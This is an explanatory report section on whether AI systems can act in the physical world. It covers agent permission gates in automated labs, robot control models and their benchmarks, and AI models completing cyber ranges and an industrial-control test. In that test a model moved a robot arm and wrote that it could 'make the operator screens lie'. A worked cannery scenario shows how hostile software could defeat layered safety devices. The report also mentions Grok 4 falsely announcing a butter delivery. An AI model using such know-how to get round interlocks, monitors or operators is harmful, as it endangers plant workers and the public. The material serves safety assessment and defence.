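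An automated laboratory can also be wrong about what it has discovered. In 2023, the A-Lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and a correction followed. According to Sisson, the A-Lab now runs experiments at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. People still have to verify the results, and their work has not sped up to match.

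### Practical skill

Much laboratory work depends on skills that people learn by doing, and advice from an AI may not replace them. In a randomized trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues compared novices who had AI help with laboratory work with novices who had none, and found no significant gain on the trial's main measure. This suggests that the novices needed more than instructions, perhaps including steady hands and the ability to recognize a healthy sample.

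The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of how much current ones would help. Its result was not statistically significant, but it may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. More importantly, the novices had to do the laboratory work themselves. An automated laboratory does the pipetting, so a person or an AI with access to one could avoid the need for manual skill. It therefore matters who may use such laboratories and what they may request.

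### Limits on what an agent may do

One approach lets an agent propose actions but not carry them out. In the Toronto system, a researcher approves limits before the work begins: the goal, the measuring method, the number of measurements and the samples the agent may use. The researcher must also switch on the agent's permission to act. After that, the agent can work without asking for approval each time, but every request passes through several layers of ordinary software before it reaches the instrument. The laboratory keeps control of the instrument's safety interlocks.

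This arrangement let the agent work for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher. In a run as long as AutoDNA's, a person who spent ten seconds approving each operation would need almost 32 hours. Researchers in these laboratories therefore mostly approve a plan, and the software has to make sure that the agent keeps to it.

During the physical experiment, the software refused or delayed 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. In most of these cases, the agent had mistakenly repeated a request, asked for a sample that was already waiting, or tried to use the instrument while another session had it. In one case, it tried to start a measurement before the researcher had given it permission to act. The software blocked the attempt, and the agent posted a message asking the researcher to enable it. The checks worked against an agent that made mistakes but accepted a refusal. Liu and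 colleagues did not test them against an agent that tried to get around them.

The experiment also exposed a gap in the approval system, unrelated to the agent's behavior. About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the maximum from 20 measurements to 30. The system had no way to amend an approved plan, so the new number went straight into the stored record, bypassing the approval step. The change was harmless, but it showed that editing the record could change a limit without approval. The researchers did not test the emergency stop during the experiment. The software checked that the method was on the approved list and the instrument was free, but not whether the experiment was dangerous. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a separate chemical safety check before a person approves the plan.

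A remote-access laboratory also has to screen its customers, which it can do by verifying who they are, asking what an experiment is for, and having a specialist review unusual requests. Logins help verify identity, but they identify an account rather than its user, so an agent using a real customer's account would look like the customer. Automatic design checks may also miss harmful experiments. The program that checked GPT-5's plates tested whether a design was scientifically valid and physically possible, and a harmful experiment can be both.

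Many biology experiments need DNA that a specialist company makes to order, so screening those orders adds a check outside the laboratory. The company can compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, check the customer, and refuse the order. Screening works the same way whether a person or an AI placed the order, but it only helps if the company does it.

A laboratory that makes its own DNA doesn't have to order any. AutoDNA makes its own, but the strands in its 2025 storage run were only eight letters long. At a yield of 97.7 percent per letter, 83 percent of such strands come out complete. At the same yield, about 10 percent of 100-letter strands would be complete, and almost none of 1,000 letters, the length of an ordinary gene.

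## How well can AI models control robots?

The robot arms in an automated laboratory mostly carry standard tubes between known positions, in a room designed for them. A robot that picks loose parts out of a bin or tidies a living room has to work out its movements as it goes, because every bin and room is different. AI models have become much better at this since 2025, though they still fail at many tasks that people find easy.

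### A slow planner and a fast controller

Humanoid robots have a roughly human shape and are meant to work in places built for people. Many run two AI models, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains. One plans the task, and the other, a vision-language-action model (VLA), takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements.

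Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, can run on such a pair of models from Google DeepMind. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a demonstration in which someone asks the robot to put a watering can into a bin on a low shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin. For longer jobs, the planning model works out the steps, passes them to the VLA and checks whether each one succeeded.

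A VLA outputs a list of numbers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself. Its inputs are text, images and the robot's readings of its own position, and its outputs are actions in numerical form. Conventional software then turns the numbers into motor signals.

The two levels run at different speeds. In Helix, a system that the California company Figure announced in February 2025, a planner with 7 billion weights updates its output seven to nine times a second. The controller has 80 million weights and sends commands 200 times a second.

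A large language model working alone is far slower. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, a study from Anthropic, estimate that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second. Language models manage one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. A standing robot behaves roughly like a weight on top of a rod, and a small lean that nothing corrects grows like this:

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t√(g/L))

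Here θ₀ is the starting lean, t the time, g the acceleration due to gravity and L the height of the weight. If the weight is one meter high and the robot starts with a lean of one degree, the lean grows by less than a tenth of a percent in the 12 milliseconds between commands at 83 a second, which the motors can easily undo. After 1.4 seconds it has reached about 40 degrees, so the robot is falling before the language model sends its next command. Grasping can also leave little time for correction, since a mug that slips from a hand one meter up hits the floor in less than half a second.

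The models' slowness is only part of the problem. Berman and colleagues paused their simulator while each model worked out its next command, but no model ever got a humanoid up from the floor. The models also completed only between 0 and 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, using a fixed arm that didn't need to balance. Much of the difficulty was in judging positions. When the researchers added a cursor that the model could move over the camera image to measure distances, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on a set of ten tasks rose from 6 to 32 percent.

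Models can make up for their slowness by writing a program that does the fast part, as Claude did with the laser. Several models wrote programs that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for almost two seconds, about as long as the test lasted.

### How a vision-language-action model learns

Developers usually start from a model that has already learned from images and text, so it can recognize a mug or a shelf. It learns to move mainly from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while software records the camera images, the joint positions and the person's commands many times a second. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model's commands come as close as possible to the person's. In its simplest form, it reduces this quantity:

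error = average of (a − f(o, i))²

The person's command is a, the robot's camera images and joint positions are o, and the instruction is i. The VLA's command is f(o, i).

Skilled operators rarely make mistakes, so their demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from one. If the robot's hand drifts two centimeters off course, the cameras show a scene that the training data barely covers. The VLA's next command is then likely to be worse, and the hand drifts further.

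Demonstrations are also slow to collect, because an hour of data takes at least an hour of a person's time. Simulation can supply more data. DeepMind announced its newest VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on November 10, 2026. During development, the language model Gemini 4 Argon generated thousands of simulated trials from a scene recorded with real cameras, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). The developers combined these trials with real demonstrations. Simulation alone tends to leave a simulation-to-reality gap, meaning that behaviors work less well on a real machine than they did in simulation. Friction and contact are hard to simulate accurately, and soft objects such as ribbons and plastic bags are even harder.

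Trial and error can teach a robot what the demonstrations left out. The robot attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes the movements that led to success more likely. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco startup, used this method for its model π*0.6 in November 2025, along with corrections from people who took over when the robot went wrong. The company reported that the extra training more than doubled successful runs per hour on some of its hardest tasks.

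A VLA that works on one robot must adapt before it can control another. Parada says that On-Device 2 typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot. In DeepMind's tests, a few hours of data per task raised the model's success rate from 6.7 to 53.3 percent on one new robot and from 24.4 to 75.6 percent on another. DeepMind acknowledges that the model has trouble with tasks unlike its training data and with robots that have many joints.

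### Success rates

The most impressive recent result comes from a pilot at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, described in Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). Apollo 2 robots running Gemini Robotics 2.5 took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed. DeepMind reports a success rate of 96 percent.

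Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists results from July 2026 for the previous version, which vary a great deal by task. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes simulation results for many VLAs, along with the number of runs. These include results for π0-FAST, an early 2025 model from Physical Intelligence.

| Model and robot | Task | Runs | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2.5, humanoid | Sorting car parts | Not given | 96% | Infobae |
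| Gemini Robotics 2, humanoid | Picking objects up from the floor | Not given | 45.7% | Innovation Post |
| Gemini Robotics 2, humanoid | Unscrewing a light bulb | Not given | 92% | Innovation Post |
| Gemini Robotics 2, humanoid | Screwing in a light bulb | Not given | 36% | Innovation Post |
| Gemini Robotics 2, humanoid | Closing a ziplock bag | Not given | 40% | Innovation Post |
| Gemini Robotics 2, two-fingered gripper | Precise insertion | Not given | 89.6% | Innovation Post |
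| π0-FAST, simulated robot | One set of test tasks | 420 | 23.3% | NVIDIA |

The 96 percent figure is hard to interpret without the number of runs. A robot that succeeded in 24 of 25 runs would score 96 percent, but its long-run rate could plausibly be 80 percent. The robots had also had a few weeks of extra training. Even if the figure is exact, a robot that handles one part a minute would make about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift, and somebody would have to find and fix those it didn't correct itself. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said that the remaining 4 percent gap will be difficult to close, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Parada, who heads robotics there, said that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy at particular jobs and the ability to do many.

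DeepMind says version 2.5 succeeds 30 to 100 percent more often than earlier versions, depending on the task. These are relative gains, so a task that earlier versions completed 40 percent of the time would now succeed between 52 and 80 percent of the time.

π0-FAST did worse on NVIDIA's other two sets of tasks, with 74 successes in 840 runs and 14 in 220. It was in 18th place on the list, so these figures show how hard the tests are rather than what the best VLAs can do.

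### Language models as planners and programmers

A planner can fail even when the robot's movements are simple. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested planners separately, using a small wheeled robot with no arms. The language model chose commands such as "drive", "rotate" and "take photo", and the robot's own software controlled the wheels. The study came from Andon Labs, the company behind Luna's shop.

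The robot's job was to deliver butter to someone in an office. Separate tests covered parts of the job, such as finding the packages by the door, working out which bag held the butter and planning a long route in short stages. Each model had five attempts at each of six tests. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts, or 40 percent. Three people who steered the same robot through a web page averaged 95 percent, although nobody had told them the tasks or the layout in advance.

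The models did worst when they had to take account of the person they were serving. In one test, the recipient had moved from the place marked on the map, and none of the six models noticed this and asked where the person was. Grok 4 announced a delivery of butter and drove back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have picked up the butter. Another failure involved stairs. A model drove closer to photograph them for a warning to people and went over the edge.

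These models are now more than a year old, but newer ones have made similar mistakes. Berman and colleagues gave several models control of a real four-legged robot, whose own software handled walking, and asked them to walk it once around the corridors of an office. All of them failed, usually because they lost track of where the robot was. In another test, Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target, a table, reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it.

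Language models have improved faster at programming robots. In August 2025, eight Anthropic employees with little robotics experience, randomly split into two teams of four, tried to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed some incorrect claims online, dismissed the easiest way to connect and eventually needed a hint.

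The experiment had only two teams and lasted one day, so it can't precisely measure how much Claude helped. But it showed how a small error in a program can become a physical hazard. The team with Claude programmed its robot to walk at one meter per second for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than five meters away. An organizer grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything.

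Before that experiment, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1 alone, and it couldn't connect to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that, less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 did the programming without a human partner. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first request and approved commands. Claude took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials to finish the four tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes, and the team without it 361.

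Claude got the robot behind the ball but still couldn't control the push well enough to bring it back. People using the manufacturer's handheld controller had brought it back after some practice. The manufacturer's software moved the legs throughout, so the result shows only that Claude can quickly learn to use a robot that can already walk.

A language model can also supervise a VLA by accepting, changing or replacing its commands. Berman and colleagues tested this with a VLA called MolmoAct. On 40 familiar tasks, MolmoAct did worse with every language model supervising it than it did alone, because the supervisors overrode commands that would have worked. MolmoAct could not do any of three new tasks alone, but with Mythos Preview supervising, it succeeded in a significant share of attempts. An AI with access to a VLA that is good at controlling joints therefore doesn't need to be good at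 it itself to move objects.

### How many robots there are

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2024. Most are arms that weld, assemble or move parts, and car and electronics makers are the biggest users. A typical arm repeats a motion an engineer programmed. A vision-language-action (VLA) model can't control the arm until someone adds cameras and connects the model to the arm's controls, so most of these robots are not ready for a general-purpose AI to use.

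There are far fewer humanoid robots. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, while its competitor IDC estimated about 18,000, probably because the firms define humanoids differently. Either figure is less than half a percent of the number of industrial robots. Many of the humanoids went to universities, exhibitions and companies that collect training data. Most of those in factories were still in pilot projects in 2026, like the ones at Mercedes-Benz.

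China makes many of the robots that this software could control. In July 2026, the United States moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds, according to TNW's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. A ban would limit how many humanoids American companies can buy, even if the models improve.

### Better software or better hands?

Roboticists disagree about what holds robots back. Some think the main obstacle is software, and that a good enough model would make existing bodies useful. Google DeepMind's results partly support this view. Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5 both control the Apollo 2 robot with the same five-fingered hand, so if the company's comparison is fair, better software accounts for much of the improvement between July and November. The product page *Gemini Robotics 2.5* claims "human-level dexterity".

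Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, disagrees. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that human skill with objects depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, but many humanoid companies train their robots mainly on video of people at work, which doesn't record touch. Brooks describes an experiment in which a person took about four times as long to pick up and light a match after an anesthetic numbed their fingertips. The person's brain and muscles still worked normally, so the delay came from the loss of sensation.

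Brooks also argues that engineers had spent decades learning how to record and process sound and images before AI models learned from them in bulk. They have no comparable experience with touch, and he doubts that collecting more video will make up for that. Developers have begun to collect touch data, though. Infobae reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 was trained partly on a dataset with 5,000 hours of handling objects by touch. If that is correct, DeepMind could test Brooks's argument by training the same model with and without that data.

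The light bulb results are compatible with both views. The robot unscrewed a bulb 92 percent of the time but screwed one in only 36 percent of the time, using the same hand. People start a screw thread largely by feel, which fits Brooks's argument. But a better model might learn to do it by sight, or from small changes in the force on the motors.

A more direct test is to let a skilled person steer the same robot with only the information the model gets. If the person succeeds where the model fails, the body is good enough and the software is at fault. In Butter-Bench, a test of this kind, people scored 95 percent and the best model scored 40, which is clear evidence that the software is at fault. The robot dog is further evidence, since people could steer it well enough to bring back the ball. However, neither robot had hands, so these results are weak evidence about what keeps robots from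 screwing in light bulbs.

An operator who watches through a camera can't feel what the robot touches, so for tasks that use the robot's hands, researchers would also have to compare operators with and without touch feedback on the same tasks. If feedback made a large difference, Brooks would be right that sensing matters. If operators did well without it, a better model could too. If they failed even with good feedback, the hand itself would probably be too weak, slow or clumsy.

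A robot can also be skillful but unable to work for long without help. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, says its G1 humanoid runs for about two hours on a battery. This is more an inconvenience than a fundamental barrier, and another Chinese company, UBTech, has shown a humanoid that swaps its own battery. Repair is harder, because worn gears and torn fingers need spare parts and somebody able to fit them. A success rate measured over a few hours doesn't show how often a robot will need repair. To measure that, manufacturers would have to run robots for months and publish how often each one stopped and how much human work it took to get it going again.

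### One operator, many machines

One operator can control many robots, even if each robot is limited in what it can do. Companies manage fleets over a network, so one control center can assign jobs, watch for faults and update software on all the machines. In July 2025, Amazon said it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot and introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the robots' routes. An AI or a person with the right permissions can therefore reach thousands of machines through one connection, without persuading or paying thousands of people.

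Sharing a model spreads its weaknesses as well. DeepMind tested whether cleverly worded requests could get its system to carry out a dangerous action, and says the system resisted about 99 percent of them when Gemini 4 Argon checked the requests. That may be reassuring for one robot, but in a fleet, a request that gets past one copy of the model is likely to get past the others. A check on the robot itself can help. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the planning model stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. But unlike an emergency stop, that check is also part of an AI model.

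The effect of cutting a robot's connection depends on where its model runs. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, according to UA.News, so a robot that uses it stops receiving new movement commands when the connection fails. DeepMind designed the smaller On-Device 2 to work without a network, so a robot running it can continue its current task after the connection is cut, although nobody can send it new instructions.

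## Can an AI reach industrial machinery, and do its safety devices hold?

Robots are a small share of the machinery that computers control. Computers have run pumps, furnaces, turbines and circuit breakers for decades, and operating these machines does not require vision or balance. An AI that got into a plant's network could use this machinery without modifying it, within whatever limits engineers have built in.

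### How computers run a plant

In a waterworks, a sensor measures the water level in a tank. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, compares the reading with the level engineers have set and starts or stops a pump. It repeats this many times a second, whether or not anyone is watching. This works much like the box with the heater, except that a fixed program makes the decisions.

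Operators monitor the process on screens in a control room. The software behind the screens, known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), collects readings from the PLCs and sends the operators' changes back to them. Operators in a large plant rarely see the tank itself, so they rely on the screens. An intruder who controls the SCADA software can therefore change both how the machinery runs and what the screens show.

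Engineers try to keep industrial systems apart from the office network, where staff read email and open attachments. Complete separation is rare, because managers want production figures and manufacturers service their equipment remotely. Firewalls limit which computers can connect, but there is often little protection behind them. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) describes industrial systems with no authentication or encryption. A device in such a system may carry out any correctly formatted command that reaches it.

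### Damage without AI

Attackers used software to damage machinery and cut off electricity long before AI agents existed. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet disabled about 1,000 centrifuges. The security company Symantec estimated that developing the program took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. The United States and Israel, which most experts believe were responsible, reportedly tested it on centrifuges of the same type.

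On December 23, 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They had been in the companies' networks for at least six months, and people operated the controls remotely during the attack. The companies restored power within about six hours, largely by sending crews to the substations to close the circuit breakers by hand.

Both attacks took months of skilled work, much of it spent learning how particular sites operated. That workload once limited such attacks to well-funded groups, and AI could reduce it.

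In the six months to October 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). Attackers also stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI. In Mexico, however, intruders who broke into several government organizations used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks. The AI identified a water utility's management interface as a possible route to the controls, but investigators found no evidence that the intruders reached them.

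### How well AI does in simulated attacks

AISI, the British institute that helped run the persuasion experiments, also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called "The Last Ones", where taking over a company's network requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all its attempts.

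Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed at first because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed the range.

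AISI's hardest range is "Zero Energy", an office network with no industrial equipment. AISI designed it with strong security and no deliberate route for an attacker (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). In the table, the run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and those for the other two ranges come from AISI.

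| Range | Model | Runs | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (office network) | Mythos Preview, first version | 10 | 3 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 | 6 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control) | Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 | 3 |
| Zero Energy (hardened office network) | GPT-6 Astra | 12 | 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 |

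GPT-6 Astra's one incomplete run ended because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time. The Zero Energy results are too consistent to be luck, but ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model that completes three of ten could have a long-run success rate between about 7 and 65 percent.

Real sites differ from these ranges in important ways. In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team to respond. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and that one standard Windows protection was off. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach internal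 services directly.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. That is long enough that an alert security team might notice the intruder, though a company without such a team might not. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also expects open-weight models, which anyone can download, to reach a similar level during 2027.

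### An AI moves a robot arm

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested two AI models on real industrial equipment and published the results on October 6, 2026. Its isolated laboratory in Virginia imitates a factory and has hundreds of devices, including PLCs, a motor and a robot arm. The firm gave the models the boundaries of the networks and general directions, but no engineering documents. The models met all eight objectives. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from breaking through the outer defenses to acting in the industrial control zone. In another, a model found the robot arm, gained administrator rights, mapped its safety zones and moved the arm.

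The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own commands, as a skilled engineer could have done. Their advantage was speed. Help Net Security says a single run combined work that used to take several specialists days. One model found a SCADA gateway with open connections to 14 devices, including every PLC it had identified. It wrote that it could command them and "make the operator screens lie". Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* cautions that this was the model's inference, and that the test did not show false measurements deceiving a real operator.

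People approved every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect. Their approval was a safety rule rather than technical help, so it doesn't count much against the models' skill. A larger weakness of the test is that Booz Allen chose the objectives, did not name the models, and sells security services. Nobody has independently repeated it.

The security company Frenos has a similar commercial interest, but its results show more of the models' weaknesses. It asked ten models to plan attacks on water and power systems. The best three produced workable plans in about 90 percent of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, but Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* puts their rate of complete success at only 17.9 to 31.9 percent. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the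 attacker didn't have. On a real site, such mistakes could halt the attack or alert the staff, but they could also stop equipment that the attacker didn't intend to affect.

### Stopping a machine at the machine

Network security is meant to keep intruders away from a machine's controls. Engineers also fit devices that limit what the machine can do even if its controls send the wrong commands. They developed most of these devices to guard against ordinary accidents, such as a broken sensor or a worker's hand in a press, but some also work against a hostile program.

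The best known safety device is the emergency stop, the large red button on most industrial machines. In the simplest design, current flowing through the button holds closed a switch that connects the motors to power. Pressing the button interrupts the current, a spring opens the switch, and the motors lose power. If a wire in this circuit breaks, the machine also stops, so the damage doesn't disable the button. The machine cannot start again until somebody releases the button.

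Removing power doesn't make every machine safe. A robot arm could drop under its own weight, so many arms have brakes that close by spring force when the power fails. A balancing humanoid robot falls over without power. Some chemical processes become more dangerous when their cooling pumps stop, so engineers leave those pumps running in an emergency. An emergency stop also depends on someone nearby noticing the danger, which may take more than 16 minutes.

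Other safety devices work without a person operating them. A mechanical limit is a physical barrier, such as a steel block that keeps an arm from swinging into a walkway. An interlock prevents a machine from operating unless set conditions are met. In a microwave oven, opening the door triggers switches that cut power to the part that produces microwaves. A factory can use an interlock to keep a press from closing while its safety gate is open.

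Large plants often add a safety controller, a computer separate from the one that runs the process. It has its own sensors and can close a valve or cut power when a reading passes a limit. This helps if the main controller crashes or receives a false reading. It can also apply rules too complicated for a simple switch, such as shutting down only when two of three sensors show high pressure.

Manual operation is the last resort. The Ukrainian companies recovered quickly because their crews could still work the breakers by hand. A plant can be run manually only if it still has hand controls, enough staff who know how to use them, and measurements that don't pass through the compromised software, such as readings from a dial on the side of a tank.

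### Hardwired and programmable protection

In a hardwired safety device, such as a stop button, wires run from the button to the motor switch, and changing what the button does means moving the wires. A remote attacker therefore needs somebody at the site, who may refuse or be caught. The attacker can change a programmable device just by sending it a message, if the device accepts new programs over a network and the attacker has the right access.

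Attackers have targeted safety controllers. Intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia used a program called Triton to reach the controllers meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. Their first break-in was in 2014, according to press accounts, so this attack, too, probably took years of preparation. In August 2017, some of the controllers detected a fault in their programs and shut the plant down safely. Nobody was hurt. The security company FireEye concluded that the intruders had probably caused the shutdown by accident while developing the ability to do physical damage.

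The plant's safety controllers were separate from its process controllers, but the intruders had gained access to a computer that engineers used to program them. Each safety controller also had a physical key switch that could block program changes, but according to the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, staff had left the switch in the position that allowed changes.

A safety device marked "hardwired" on a drawing may still be vulnerable to a remote attacker. Many modern emergency stop buttons send their signal to a programmable safety controller, which then cuts the power. A stop button on a touchscreen only sends a command to the software. To tell whether a device is safe from remote attack, engineers have to trace the whole path from the button to the motor and check whether anyone can change any part of it remotely.

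In one run of the Booz Allen test, a local-control setting on a motor prevented a model from starting the motor remotely. Nobody can change such a setting over the network if it is a physical switch on the motor's panel, but an intruder with administrator rights may be able to change it if it is stored in the motor's software.

### A heated vessel under hostile control

Consider a cannery that sterilizes cans in a sealed vessel with 500 kilograms of water at 121 °C. The steam presses on the walls at about twice atmospheric pressure. The vessel is rated for six times atmospheric pressure and has three protections:

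- The PLC's program switches off the heater at 130 °C.
- A separate safety controller cuts the heater's power at 140 °C.
- A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure reaches five times atmospheric, at about 152 °C. The valve then lets steam out.

Now assume that all the networked software is hostile. It turns the 50-kilowatt heater to full power while the operator's screen still reads 121 °C. Ignoring heat losses and the cans themselves, the water warms at this rate:

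dT/dt = P/(mc)

P is the heater's power, m is the mass of the water, and c is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of water by one degree, about 4,300 joules. The temperature rises by 1.4 degrees a minute.

After about six and a half minutes, the water passes 130 °C, but nothing happens because the attacker has removed that limit from the PLC's program. It reaches 140 °C after about 14 minutes. A safety controller that accepts changes over the network cannot be relied on, because the attacker may have reprogrammed it too. A safety controller with its own thermometer and a key switch that blocks changes cuts the power, which ends the danger.

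If the safety controller has failed, the relief valve opens after about 22 minutes. To hold the pressure steady, the valve must release steam as fast as the heater produces it. Turning a kilogram of water into steam at that temperature takes about 2.1 million joules, so the heater produces about 24 grams a second. A valve that can pass more than this will keep the vessel from bursting, whatever the software does.

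The valve is therefore the only one of the three that works regardless of how the network is arranged, but it doesn't switch off the heater. If no fresh water enters, the vessel will boil dry after about six hours, and the heater may then overheat and start a fire. A thermal fuse in the heater's power line would prevent this.

A relief valve can also stick, which matters more when somebody is deliberately causing the danger. Suppose that the PLC overheats the vessel by accident once in ten years, and that the safety controller and the valve each fail one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance that all three protections fail is:

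0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

The chance that the PLC, the safety controller and the valve all fail together is one in 100,000. But an attacker who controls the PLC and the safety controller can overheat the vessel deliberately, and the only remaining protection is the valve, which has a one-in-100 chance of failing. If the attacker did this to 100 such vessels, one valve would fail on average. An AI that could reach many plants at once would make rare mechanical failures matter much more, so operators would need to test their valves often or fit a second one.

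Engineers also have to choose a relief valve that can release steam or gas as fast as the equipment could ever produce it. The cannery's valve only has to handle steam from a 50-kilowatt heater. In a chemical plant, hostile software might open the feed valves and start a reaction that produces gas faster than the relief valve can release it. A fixed narrow section in the feed pipe could limit the flow even if the software opened the feed valves fully.

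### Harm within the permitted range

Safety devices prevent a machine from leaving its permitted range, but it can also cause harm within that range. If the hostile software ran the cannery's vessel at 111 °C, none of the three protections would act. The heat would kill the most dangerous bacterial spores about ten times more slowly than usual, and a batch heated for the usual time could make people ill. A thermometer and recorder with no connection to the control network would reveal the low temperature, provided someone compared its readings with the screen before shipping the cans.

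Opening circuit breakers caused the blackout in Ukraine, but electricity companies need to open them for repairs, so a device that always prevented it would make the grid less safe. Water pumps and supermarket refrigerators also have to be stopped for repairs. Yeni Şafak reports that hackers in France manipulated supermarket refrigeration systems, which spoiled food and started fires. A fuse can help prevent fires, but switching off a refrigerator won't blow a fuse, and the food will still spoil.

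## Could an AI design and build robots for itself?

People built the heaters, laboratories, robots and factories that an AI might control. An AI that could build its own robots would depend less on what people have already connected to a network. The work involves designing a body, designing the controller that moves it, making the parts, and assembling and repairing the machine. AI systems can now do much of the design work for small, simple robots. 3D printers and outside manufacturers can make many of the parts, but people still do almost all of the assembly and buy the motors, chips and batteries.

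### Evolving a body in simulation

Programs were designing robot bodies long before language models could. In 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that could swim, walk, jump or follow a light. Many later design programs use some version of the same loop:

1. Encode. The program stores a body and its controller as data, such as a list of blocks, the joints between them and the signals that move each joint.
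2. Simulate. A physics program calculates how the creature moves over a few seconds.
3. Score. Each creature gets a number, for example its average speed.
4. Vary. The program discards the low scorers and makes altered copies of the others.
5. Repeat. Steps 2 to 4 run again for many generations.
6. Build. People or machines make the best design.

Sims stopped before step 6. He typically simulated 300 creatures at a time, kept the best fifth, and continued for 50 to 100 generations. Some evolved to paddle with flippers, and others to hop or crawl like inchworms. He warned that creatures would evolve to use any mistake in the simulated physics, such as a bug that created energy from nothing.

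Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, added the last step. Their program started with 200 machines that had no parts. Random changes added bars, motors that lengthened or shortened a bar, and artificial neurons that controlled the motors. The program scored each machine by how far it moved in 12 cycles of its controller. After 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 simulations, the best machines had around 20 parts and could crawl.

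Another program turned the winning stick figures into solid shapes with ball joints, and a 3D printer made each body in one piece in 12 to 22 hours. People then snapped in standard motors. All three robots crawled, using the same movements as in the simulation. They had no sensors, so they couldn't react to their surroundings.

### A walking robot in under 30 seconds

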